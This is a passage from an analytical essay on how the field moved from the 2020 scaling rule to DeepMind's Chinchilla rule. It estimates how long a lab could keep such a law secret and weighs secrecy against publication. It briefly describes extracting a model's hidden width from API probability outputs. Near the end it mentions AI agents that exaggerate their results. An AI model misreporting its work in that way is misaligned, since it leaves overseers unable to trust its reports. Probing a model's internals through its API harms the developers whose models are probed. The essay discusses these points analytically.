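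The general idea was in circulation. In a forum discussion after Altman's meeting, one participant suggested that OpenAI was training a model like GPT-3 for much longer. The participant argued that GPT-3 had not been trained on even one full pass of its data, that longer training helped more than most design changes, and that some enormous undertrained models had been disappointing. When another attendee asked whether Altman had said this or whether it was an inference, the participant could not remember. So at least one outsider had worked out the right direction from public facts, but without an exponent or a ratio to plan a model with.

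High token counts in other models are poor evidence that their developers had noticed the problem with the 2020 rule. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained its 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 402 billion tokens in 2021, or 67 per parameter. OpenAI had already trained the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 45 tokens per parameter, which makes GPT-J's ratio less remarkable. EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with about 23 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's ratio. The simplest explanation is that a group with limited hardware could not train anything bigger and gave the model roughly the customary amount of text.

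Anthropic was not applying the 2020 rule, even though its founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 paper. In December 2021 it described models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The largest had 7.7 tokens per parameter, and under the corrected constants that split between parameters and tokens wasted only about 7% of the compute. For the same budget, the 2020 rule gives 160 to 260 billion parameters, depending on how one counts compute.

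That still doesn't show that Anthropic had found the better rule. It trained every model in the series on 400 billion tokens, even the smallest, with 13 million parameters, which suggests that it was following a convention rather than calculating how to split compute between model size and data. It also wanted the models for experiments with human feedback, which are cheaper to run on smaller models.

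### When DeepMind knew

DeepMind held the law privately for a while after finding it, because it still had to train Chinchilla and write the paper. No public source gives the dates, but one can put limits on them.

Rae and colleagues report that DeepMind trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020. A lab that knew the 2022 rule is very unlikely to have used its largest compute budget to train a model with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so the discovery almost certainly came later. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, so on similar hardware its training would also have taken about 38 days. If testing it on about 150 tasks and writing the paper took some weeks more, training probably began by January 2022 at the latest, and most of the 400 small runs must have come before it. DeepMind therefore had the law to itself for at least about three months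 and less than 15.

Another DeepMind study suggests a date in the later part of that range. In February 2022, a team that included Hoffmann, Borgeaud and Arthur Mensch, the first three names on the Chinchilla paper, published scaling laws for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The team had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as OpenAI had in 2020. The Chinchilla paper criticises this choice because it may have understated the benefits of such models. The researchers had probably not yet seen the problem when they planned the study, presumably in 2021.

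DeepMind also published a clue in December 2021. Borgeaud and colleagues described a model that looks up passages in a huge text collection while it makes predictions, which in effect increased the data it saw about tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues later cited the result as a sign that performance depends more on data than people had thought. No other lab is publicly known to have drawn that conclusion from it.

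Holding back a result for some months was normal for DeepMind at the time. It had finished Gopher, a stronger model than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 and told nobody outside the company for a year.

### How fast others acted once the rule was public

BLOOM's extra 25 billion tokens were the first visible response, and a very small one. Some teams that started later still used the old proportions. Tsinghua University began training its GLM-130B in May 2022, more than a month after DeepMind's paper, and gave it about 400 billion tokens, or 3 per parameter. By then the team would already have arranged its model design, data and computer time.

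The large developers that published details took roughly a year or more:

| Model | Published | Months after DeepMind's paper | Tokens per parameter | Developer's own fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion (Meta) | February 2023 | 11 | 21 | none published |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 13 | not disclosed | size and data grow about equally |
| DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion | January 2024 | 21 | 30 | size grows as C^0.52 |
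| Llama 3, 405 billion (Meta) | July 2024 | 28 | 39 | size grows as C^0.47 |

Meta trained LLaMA between December 2022 and February 2023, so about eight months passed before the run started. Part of that time presumably went into data, since the two largest LLaMA models needed 1.4 trillion tokens and OPT's collection had held 180 billion. Meta also went well past the new rule by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a trillion tokens. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits Meta's team with shifting attention from the cost of training a model to the cost of running it.

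Google, DeepSeek and Meta each repeated DeepMind's measurement before committing to a large run, and each got an exponent near 0.5. For Llama 3, Meta's fit recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens, and the company trained a model of almost that size on almost that much data. The ratio of tokens to parameters varied with the data, but no exponent was close to the earlier 0.73. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable fits, so it is not known how fast they moved away from the 2020 rule.

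### Why the correction took 26 months

Trust in OpenAI's published rule partly explains why the field kept to it. The rule came from a careful paper whose results lay on straight lines, and GPT-3 seemed to confirm it by working so well. Checking the rule could even strengthen this trust, as when BigScience used similar methods and got a similar answer. But trust can't be the full explanation, because hardly anyone followed the rule exactly. BigScience itself set aside its own fit and more than halved the recommended model size.

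The habit of training on 300 billion tokens explains the actual models better. Hoffmann and colleagues trace it to the 2020 rule and to GPT-3's training setup. A team that used the same amount of text as OpenAI could compare its model with GPT-3 directly and knew that the setup worked. But the habit meant that nearly all the large models of the period varied in size and hardly at all in amount of data, so even someone who collected every published result would have had almost no basis for estimating the value of more text.

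Scarce data limited some teams, but not DeepMind or OpenAI. BigScience could not have trained on a trillion tokens without repeating data, and neither could Meta with the collection it used for OPT. DeepMind trained Gopher on about an eighth of the text it had, and OpenAI did not use all its data for GPT-3 either. Both could have trained a smaller model for longer without collecting more data, but they apparently did not think it worthwhile.

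Size also brought prestige. BigScience set a goal of building a model with more than 100 billion parameters before it finished its scaling study, and Hugging Face announced the resulting model as the first of that size for languages such as Spanish, French and Arabic. A model of 50 billion parameters would have been better by the 2022 rule, but it would not have met that goal. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a "race to train larger and larger models" and suggest that it produced models that performed well below what was possible with the same compute. This motive is hard to separate from honest belief in the 2020 rule, since both favored larger models.

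Because large runs were expensive, labs trained their largest models only once and never saw what a different split of compute between model size and data would have given at full scale. This explains why no lab found the error by accident, but not why nobody ran the cheap two-model test at 10^21 FLOP.

Although OpenAI had the most experience, it perhaps had the least need to look for a better split of compute between model size and training data. Gwern's comment suggests that after GPT-3 the company was busy turning the model into a product, and that no public competitor was convincingly better. If so, a better split was worth less to OpenAI in 2021 than it would have been in a close race.

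The habit of copying GPT-3's token count and the trust in OpenAI's paper were probably the most important of these reasons. They applied to nearly every team, while a shortage of data affected only some. They also explain why teams didn't run the small experiments, which the cost of large runs doesn't explain.

### What this implies about cheap rediscovery

The low price of a sweep did not mean that somebody would find the law quickly. About ten teams could afford a sweep, but only one of them published the law in 26 months. OpenAI may have had it or something close to it by late 2021, and Anthropic may have too, though that is less likely. Even if both did, most of the field was still training models on fewer than 3 tokens per parameter.

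The 26 months somewhat overstate the delay. Few organisations had a reason to care before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and it took most of them a year or more to build a comparable model. A typical rival had both the means and the motive for perhaps 12 to 18 months. Labs also published late, so some models that look like new mistakes in 2022 came from decisions made in 2021.

Teams that tried to measure the split could also get it wrong. OpenAI's follow-up later in 2020, BigScience and DeepMind all made public attempts after the 2020 paper, and two of the three gave the wrong answer. The sample is tiny and the two failures shared some methods, but it means that the expected cost of finding the law was higher than the price of one cheap sweep. Even at several times that price, a lack of money was not what stopped these teams.

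Google, DeepSeek and Meta all measured the split after March 2022, using much the same method as DeepMind. By then they knew that the 2020 rule was wrong and roughly what the new answer should be. Before then, a rival had to begin to doubt the rule on its own, and the record suggests that this step took the most time.

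## Estimating how long a lab could have kept the law to itself

The secret and the lead it gives a lab start and end at different times. The secret starts when the lab finishes its small training runs. It ends as soon as a rival finds the law, someone passes it on, or outsiders infer it from the lab's products. The lead starts later, when the lab's first large model built with the law is ready. It can outlast the secret, because a rival that has just learned the law still has to gather text and train a model.

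How long the rival takes depends mostly on how much text it already has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how labs with little compute try to compete, assumes about three months for the training run alone. Meta published LLaMA 11 months after DeepMind's paper. A rival that already had most of the text could check the law and prepare its data in perhaps three months, so with training, six months is a reasonable estimate for a fast rival.

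Evidence from other industries gives a similar range. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators took 70% as long as the original developer. If DeepMind needed a year to get from its first small runs to a finished Chinchilla, which is a guess, an average imitator would need about eight months. But in about half of the cases the figure was below 40% or above 100%, which here would mean less than five months or more than twelve.

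### How a one-sentence rule gets out

Under the 2022 rule, a model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Anyone who knew this could tell another company without copying a file. That company could confirm the claim with a sweep costing a few thousand dollars, so it wouldn't have to trust the person who told it. Even a vaguer remark, such as "train smaller models for much longer", would be enough to prompt the right experiment.

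Most know-how is harder to move between labs than a scaling law. In an interview for *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's two hosts, said that large models require experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, so someone with a unique idea may lack the rest of the team needed to use it. That would not have held back the labs that had already trained models of GPT-3's size, because they had the team and the chips and lacked only the scaling law.

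In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American industrial firms on how quickly rivals learned about their new technology. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked. It is unclear whether a scaling law would leak faster or slower, because it is much easier to pass on than a chemical process, but a rival can't buy it and take it apart.

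Some of this leakage happens in conversation. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often need unpublished specialised knowledge, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors. In 2024 the other podcast host, Shawn Wang, similarly said that ideas spread between AI labs at San Francisco parties, among people who had studied or worked together, and through staff who leave. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so those staff can go straight to a rival. DeepMind is based in London, where employers can enforce such agreements for a limited time, so its secrets might have lasted somewhat longer.

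Staff moves give a rough estimate of the risk. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 of them had left DeepMind by August 2026, or about 11% a year. Of all the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If both rates had applied to the Chinchilla paper's 22 authors, the chance of at least one joining one of those labs would have been about 80% within a year and 90% within 18 months.

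These percentages are probably too high for 2021, when fewer rivals were bidding for DeepMind's staff. A lab could also tell only five people, which would lower the chance of such a move within 18 months to about 40%. But limiting the secret to so few would be hard, because anyone who sets up the training run can see the model's size and the number of tokens.

The researchers' later moves fit the higher estimate fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues listed four people as equal contributors, and three of them had left or were leaving within two years. Jordan Hoffmann joined the startup Inflection AI in 2022, according to BTW Media's *Jordan Hoffmann, DeepMind scientist, is leading Microsoft AI's new London hub*. Arthur Mensch co-founded the French company Mistral AI in April 2023. Laurent Sifre had given notice by early 2024, as Android Central's *Two Google DeepMind scientists could be leaving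 to found AI startup* reported. Another author, Karén Simonyan, co-founded Inflection, according to *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*.

The most relevant move was by Jack Rae, who had led the Gopher project. IQ.wiki's *Jack Rae* dates his announcement that he was joining OpenAI to July 2022. That is 18 months after January 2021, the earliest DeepMind is likely to have had the law.

Something similar happened at OpenAI. By the end of 2021, five of the 2020 paper's ten authors were at Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders had spent only two to four years at OpenAI. A lab that tried to hide a scaling law could therefore expect to lose some of the people who knew it best, perhaps to a direct competitor.

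None of these moves shows that anyone revealed a secret. DeepMind had already published the law before Rae's announcement, and it might have worked harder to keep him if the law had still been secret. Staff can also leave and keep quiet. Still, the timing of the moves and Mansfield's survey both make 12 to 18 months a sensible guess for how long the law would have taken to leak.

### What a product reveals about its size

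When a lab sells access to a model, outsiders can estimate the model's size from its price and speed, because larger models cost more to run and usually generate text more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

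An outsider whose estimate of Chinchilla's size was off by a factor of two would have put it between 35 and 140 billion parameters, and so would still have seen that it was smaller than GPT-3. But price alone is a poor guide to a model's size. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that providers' prices for the same model often differ tenfold, though size predicts price fairly well within one provider's range. A lab with a secret could charge the usual price for a large model, slow its responses down and keep the savings as profit.

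An outsider can learn more from some interfaces than from price and speed. A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from a list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. If the interface returns those probabilities, an outsider can collect them for thousands of prompts and work out the width by counting how many independent directions they vary in. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

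For a standard design, the width leads to an estimate of the size:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Gopher and Chinchilla both had 80 layers, with widths of 16,384 and 8,192. The formula gives 258 billion and 64 billion parameters, close to the true figures. An outsider would have to guess the number of layers, and a lab can block the method by returning only text. Nobody had published this attack in 2021, so a rival would have had to invent it.

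A rival that knows the model's size also needs the number of training tokens, which it can't calculate without knowing the training compute. It might estimate the compute from the lab's chips and the length of the run, but labs rarely disclose either.

If rivals had learned in 2021 that a 70-billion-parameter model was beating Gopher, they could have attributed the result to cleaner text, a better network design, a system for looking up facts, or longer training. Longer training was one of the easiest of these explanations to test, so a lab that took the result seriously would probably have found the law within months. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which labs work much harder on a problem once another lab has shown it is solvable. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold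 2 within seven months.

A lab can prevent all of this by keeping the model for internal use. It would then lose the savings on serving customers.

### Three scenarios from January 2021

Each scenario below starts from the same assumptions:

1. The holder knows the law in January 2021, the earliest plausible date for DeepMind.
2. The holder has enough text and finishes its first model in April 2021. Chinchilla's run would take about 38 days of that time.
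3. The rival starts with a model like Gopher and scales it up by the 2020 exponents.
4. The labs have equal compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, and their other methods improve 2.8-fold a year.
5. The rival needs six months from learning the law to finishing a model with it.

The lead is the time the rival would need to match the holder's newest model without the law. The estimate uses the corrected constants and the same conversion from compute to months as before. In April 2021, the lead is 5 months. The last column shows how long it could become by the time the rival has built its own model using the law.

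| Scenario | Rival learns the law | Rival's first model with it | How long the holder stays ahead | Lead by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival finds it early | September 2021 | March 2022 | 11 months | up to 7 months |
| Someone leaks it | January to July 2022 | July 2022 to January 2023 | 15 to 21 months | up to 8 or 9 months |
| No leak, slow rediscovery | March 2023 | September 2023 | 29 months | up to 11 months |

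If the rival is as slow as Meta, the holder stays ahead for five months longer in every row.

The September 2021 date comes from Sam Altman's remarks about GPT-4, which suggest that OpenAI may have had the law, or something close to it, by then. If so, that is the latest OpenAI could have found it, and an earlier date is more likely. If OpenAI found the law at the same time as the holder and moved equally fast, the holder would have no lead over OpenAI. It would still be ahead of Google, Meta and the others until they found the law or heard about it.

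The slow scenario assumes that rivals take another 26 months from January 2021, as long as the field took to correct the 2020 rule in public. A second lab might have needed even longer. But the holder would have had trouble using all that time, because by September 2023 its compute-optimal model would have needed about 7.7 trillion tokens, more than three times the size of DeepMind's whole MassiveText collection.

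A leak after 12 to 18 months seems the most likely of the three for the field as a whole, because any one of a few dozen people could talk. Slow rediscovery requires all of them to keep quiet for more than two years while rivals try to hire them.

Secrecy would have added little to the first model's lead. If the holder had published the law in April 2021 together with that model, a fast rival would have used the law to finish its own model in October. Without the law, the same rival would have matched the first model in September through more compute and better methods. Secrecy after April would therefore have helped only with later models. This result depends on the rate of progress. Counting compute growth alone, the rival would have needed eight months without the law, so publishing would have shortened the holder's lead by about two months.

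These figures also assume smooth progress, as if every lab trained a slightly larger model each month. But more than two years passed between the release of GPT-3 and the end of GPT-4's training. With gaps that long between large models, when a rival happens to start its next run can matter more than the rule.

### The ceiling on the lead

The rival is never further behind than the time it needs to make up the gain with more compute and better methods, however long the secret lasts. For a gain of 2.5, that is four or five months. The lead in the scenarios grows only because the gain grows with compute, from 2.6 in April 2021 to 4.2 a year later and about 10 by September 2023.

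The later figures are upper limits, because they assume that by September 2023 the rival would be training a model of 3.8 trillion parameters on only about 790 billion tokens. Google had already moved away from such proportions with PaLM, whose gain of 1.7 corresponds to a lead of less than three months. If rivals had kept adding text as Google did, the lead might never have passed five months.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also found that private techniques add little to the performance of the strongest models. They compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. That share may be too high, because they estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which would mean that GPT-4.5 used about eight times as much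 as Grok 4, the largest known training run. But even if compute grows only 4- or 5-fold a year, that growth soon outweighs a 2- to 4-fold gain from private techniques.

The ceiling would be higher if everyone kept their improvements private, because rivals could then rely only on compute growth and their own discoveries. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that proprietary advances could make developers with small budgets catch up much more slowly, but would not stop them in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

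Larger budgets also make the mistake easier to notice, especially for a lab that keeps training on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model trained on that much text would remove only 28% of Gopher's reducible loss. With ten times Gopher's compute, the lab would lower its loss by 0.028, compared with 0.061 for a lab that started at the same loss and used the best split between parameters and tokens. A rival following the 2020 exponents would lower its loss by 0.049, so its mistake would be much harder to notice.

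Either rival would see loss fall by less than the trend in the 2020 paper predicts, which is about 0.2. But even the best split falls well short of that forecast. A lab could easily conclude from the shortfall that it was approaching the limit of how well text can be predicted, and keep the same split.

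## Deciding whether scaling know-how is worth guarding

To keep a result secret, a lab has to limit what its staff can publish and whom they can tell. A lab with a new result can judge whether the extra lead is worth that cost by asking five questions:

1. How large is the gain? The lab should convert its compute-equivalent gain into months at the rate its rivals are improving. If the answer is only a month or two, the timing of the next training run will probably matter more.
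2. Does the gain grow with compute? If so, the lead widens for as long as the secret holds.
3. How easily could a rival find it alone? This depends on what the experiments cost and on whether anyone has a reason to run them.
4. How easily could it leak? A secret is safest when it takes many pages to explain, few people need to know it and the lab's products don't reveal it.
5. What would a rival still lack if it had the idea? It might need data, code, specialised staff or months of trial and error.

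Hiding an idea adds little to the holder's lead over a rival that lacks much else, because that rival will stay behind even after it hears the idea. Secrecy adds most when a capable rival lacks only the idea, but such ideas are usually easy to pass on.

The 2022 rule's gain of about 2.5-fold at Gopher's budget was worth four or five months, which is useful but not exceptional. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Dario Amodei as writing in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements. He put the frequent ones at about 1.2-fold, the medium ones at about 2-fold and the rare large ones at about 10-fold. The best reason to keep the rule secret is that its gain grows with compute, although, as Tillman argued, this also makes the gain easier to notice.

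The case for guarding the rule is weaker on the other three questions. A rival that doubted the 2020 rule could find the new one for a few thousand dollars. The new rule also fits in one sentence, and OpenAI and Google already had the chips and engineers to use it. DeepMind had good reason to hold the rule back until it had trained Chinchilla, but little reason to build a system of secrecy around it afterwards.

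### Secrets that are harder to copy

The forum post compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent version of nanochat that matches it on reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73. It splits this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The figures in this breakdown are guesses by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models. The saving also built up over seven years, so one lab's advantage over its rivals at any moment would be smaller.

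Good data is easier to protect than a scaling law. A researcher who changes jobs can describe the data filters from memory, but the new employer still has to build the dataset. If the first lab paid experts to write some of the material, the new employer has to pay for its own.

A training method with many interlocking details is also hard to transfer to another lab. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters, which saves compute. The post puts the saving at about 2-fold, or perhaps 3-fold for the highly optimised version in DeepSeek-V3. The extra saving comes from many separate refinements, and a rival that copied only some of them might get little of it. Software tuned to one lab's chips is even harder for a rival to reuse, but it loses value quickly because the lab must redo much of the tuning when it changes hardware.

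| Question | 2022 rule | Data pipeline | Method with interlocking details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | about 2.5-fold at Gopher's budget | possibly several-fold | 2- to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts |
| Growth with compute | strong | uncertain | depends on the method |
| Finding it alone | cheap, once someone doubts the old rule | slow, with many choices to test | slow, because the parts interact |
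| Leaking | one sentence is enough | the ideas leak more easily than the data | takes code or several people |
| What a rival still lacks | more text, at some labs | the data itself | engineering work and suitable hardware |

### The case for guarding

People who want labs to protect their methods argue that algorithmic breakthroughs will soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. In their view, labs will run short of data for scaling up existing methods, so progress will depend on new ideas that only a few leading labs have. They consider it inconsistent for a government to restrict chip exports while its labs leak methods worth as much as the chips. They also think secrecy is practical, because some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

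The 2022 rule alone falls far short of a 100-fold advantage, but gains from separate methods can multiply. Five secrets that each gave a 2.5-fold gain would together give about 98-fold if their gains didn't overlap. At the combined growth rate of 11.5-fold a year used for 2022, that is a lead of nearly two years. The argument is therefore stronger for a large collection of secrets than for a single one. But to hold that lead, the lab would have to keep all five secret while its rivals found none of their own.

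In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei described a way to guard scaling know-how. He called design changes that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as owning more compute. Anthropic had recently begun to tell staff about a given multiplier only if they needed to know. Only a very small number of people could then leak everything, though a larger number could leak one secret each. He encouraged other companies to do the same.

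Patel asked whether the knowledge behind a new model was more like a blueprint or a skill learned through practice. Amodei answered that some secrets are like a "one line equation" and others are more complicated. He thought the best protection for both kinds was to limit who knew them, and said that if 1,000 people at a company all knew every secret, there was guaranteed to be a leaker and a spy among them.

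This approach suits a change inside the training code, which most staff can use without understanding. It suits the 2022 rule less well, because too many people have to see the model's size and token count.

### How much private technique explains

Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier is the main evidence against guarding. Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted it into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score after allowing for guessing. They then fitted

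log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect measures whatever makes one company's models consistently better for their compute. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute-equivalent gain. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 is a gain of about 61-fold compared with small developers, and DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is a gain of 2.3-fold. Shared progress over the whole period is a gain of 7.5-fold.

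Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first part of the sample, scoring 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 was the best in the last part, scoring 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. OpenAI's developer effect is larger than Meta's by the equivalent of about 2.2 times the compute. That advantage is close to the gain from the 2022 rule, and it looks small only when compared with the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute that the researchers estimated.

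The method can't measure the value of a technique that every lab has, because such a technique doesn't explain differences between labs. The sample starts in October 2022, after DeepMind had published its rule. If DeepMind had kept the rule secret and its rivals hadn't found it, the benefit would have appeared in DeepMind's developer effect. But that effect also includes the benefits of good data, skilled engineering, training on other models' outputs and preparing for the test, so it doesn't show which of these a company should guard.

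The estimates are weakest for the companies with the most to keep secret. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to having about 10 times a small developer's compute, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to nearly 80 times. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern without them. They also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Including these lowered the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, though compute was still the largest factor.

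The result also depends on how much an extra unit of compute helps a large model. The figure of 0.79 comes from models of all sizes. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, it fell to 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, while at 0.79 it would explain more than the whole rise. Shared progress would be worth about a 50-fold increase in compute. The smaller fit uses only 61 models, but it is another sign that the share of 80 to 90% may be too high.

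Private techniques mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and private and shared techniques contributed about equally. Small models take little compute to train, so a company can train them repeatedly to refine its methods. It can also train them on the outputs of larger models. A company that sells small, cheap models may therefore have more reason to guard its techniques than one that competes only for the best score. The 2022 rule would have helped such a company very little, because the gain from the rule is small at small budgets.

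### What secrecy costs the holder

The first drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't correct the lab's mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the constants in DeepMind's paper only because it included a chart of the results. A lab with a single secret measurement might not notice such a mistake until it had paid for a large model.

Confidential review can recover some of this benefit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR saw a private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning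 threshold. METR contributed a different reading of figures Anthropic already had.

Secrecy also slows the spread of knowledge inside a company. PaLM may be an example, since Google trained it with roughly the old balance of model size and training data when DeepMind had probably already found the better rule. At the 2020 cloud price, PaLM's compute would have cost about $38 million, and a better-balanced model could have matched it for about $22 million. That $16 million difference exceeds the roughly $13 million that the rule could save on one run of Chinchilla's size, so a single team that doesn't know the rule can cancel the saving from keeping it secret.

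The effect on recruitment is harder to estimate. Researchers build their reputations partly through papers, so a lab that forbids publication may have to pay more to attract them. Publication also shows competitors whom to hire. The Chinchilla authors who soon left for other AI companies presumably benefited from having their names on a well-known paper. For a lab that already pays very high salaries, harder recruitment is probably a smaller drawback of secrecy than losing outside corrections or sharing results more slowly within the lab.

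### Safety arguments, and whether publishing sped up a race

The safety case for secrecy is that a published method helps careless or hostile developers as much as careful ones. A leading lab that keeps its advantage also has more time to test a model before releasing it. This only helps if the lead is long enough and the lab chooses to use it for safety. A lead of four or five months would allow some extra testing, but it is shorter than the year or two that many people hope for.

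A public scaling law helps outsiders estimate how good a lab's models could be from the compute it owns, so they can check the lab's claims and prepare for what it may build next. If labs keep the law secret, governments and independent researchers have to rely on the labs' own forecasts.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to separate safety from commercial interest. In a letter to a British House of Commons committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) defended removing evidence from an outside assessment. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that removing it made the assessment hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a confidential copy and wrote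 that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one matters more. Confidential disclosure to a regulator or legislature would reduce the problem, since it allows scrutiny without giving the method to competitors. It would also increase the number of people who could leak the method, and that risk matters far more for a one-sentence rule than for a complicated method.

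DeepMind's decision to publish probably sped up AI development, but only by the few months the rule was worth to a typical lab. The rule also made strong models cheaper to run, which encouraged wider use. But about ten teams were already competing to build large models, and rivals would probably have learned the rule within a year or two anyway.

Publishing helped followers more than leaders. If OpenAI had the rule by late 2021, the paper taught it little and removed part of its advantage over Meta and others. A smaller gap may put more pressure on the leader to release models early, but it also makes it harder for one company to gain power that nobody can check. For a secret worth a few months, neither effect seems large enough to decide whether to guard it.

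### What the evidence from late 2026 implies

Labs now guard facts about how quickly they do research, as well as their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Even a statement that some approach works can help a rival decide where to look.

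*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

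This makes it risky to apply Mertens and colleagues' result to 2026, since their data end in March 2025. It also suggests that a way of doing research faster would be a more valuable secret than a better scaling law. A better scaling law provides a single gain, and at the fastest rate of progress considered earlier, a 2.5-fold gain is worth about three months. A lab that could do research twice as fast would keep extending its lead. After a year, it would be a year ahead of an equal rival that had kept to the old pace, or about five months ahead if the speed-up were 1.4-fold.

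But rivals also use AI in their research. If every lab progressed twice as fast, the 2.5-fold gain would be worth about six weeks, and rivals would probably find the method sooner. Faster research would shorten the useful life of ordinary secrets but make the AI tools that sped it up more important to protect.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could match a training method it didn't know about, without help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to know about it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly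 identical runs until one scored better by chance.

Two newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training, and so did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. An AI agent given a leaked description of a method like this still can't reproduce the full benefit, though skilled engineers might. Such a secret should therefore still last about as long as human researchers take to find it and make it work. The test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye expect to repeat it as models improve.

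A scaling sweep is a much easier task for an AI agent than open-ended research, because it has a fixed procedure and a numerical result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) notes that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, described in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), AI helped with four recent improvements, but people came up with a deeper one, the Muon optimiser, which cut training time by 21%.

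The OpenRSI Index, a set of tests for AI research agents, already includes a series of training runs from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One attempt takes 18,432 H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $58,000 at the hourly price in Karpathy's nanochat study. That study used about 32 chip-hours, roughly a hundredth of what Owen and Bye gave each model.

A secret like the 2022 rule would probably not last as long now as it would have in 2021. The slow step then was doubting the published rule, and a lab with capable agents can now have them recheck such rules routinely. But someone would still have to check the agents' work, because agents that exaggerate their results are a poor safeguard against errors like OpenAI's in 2020, when a wrong answer fitted the data almost perfectly.

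### Which current scaling laws pass the test

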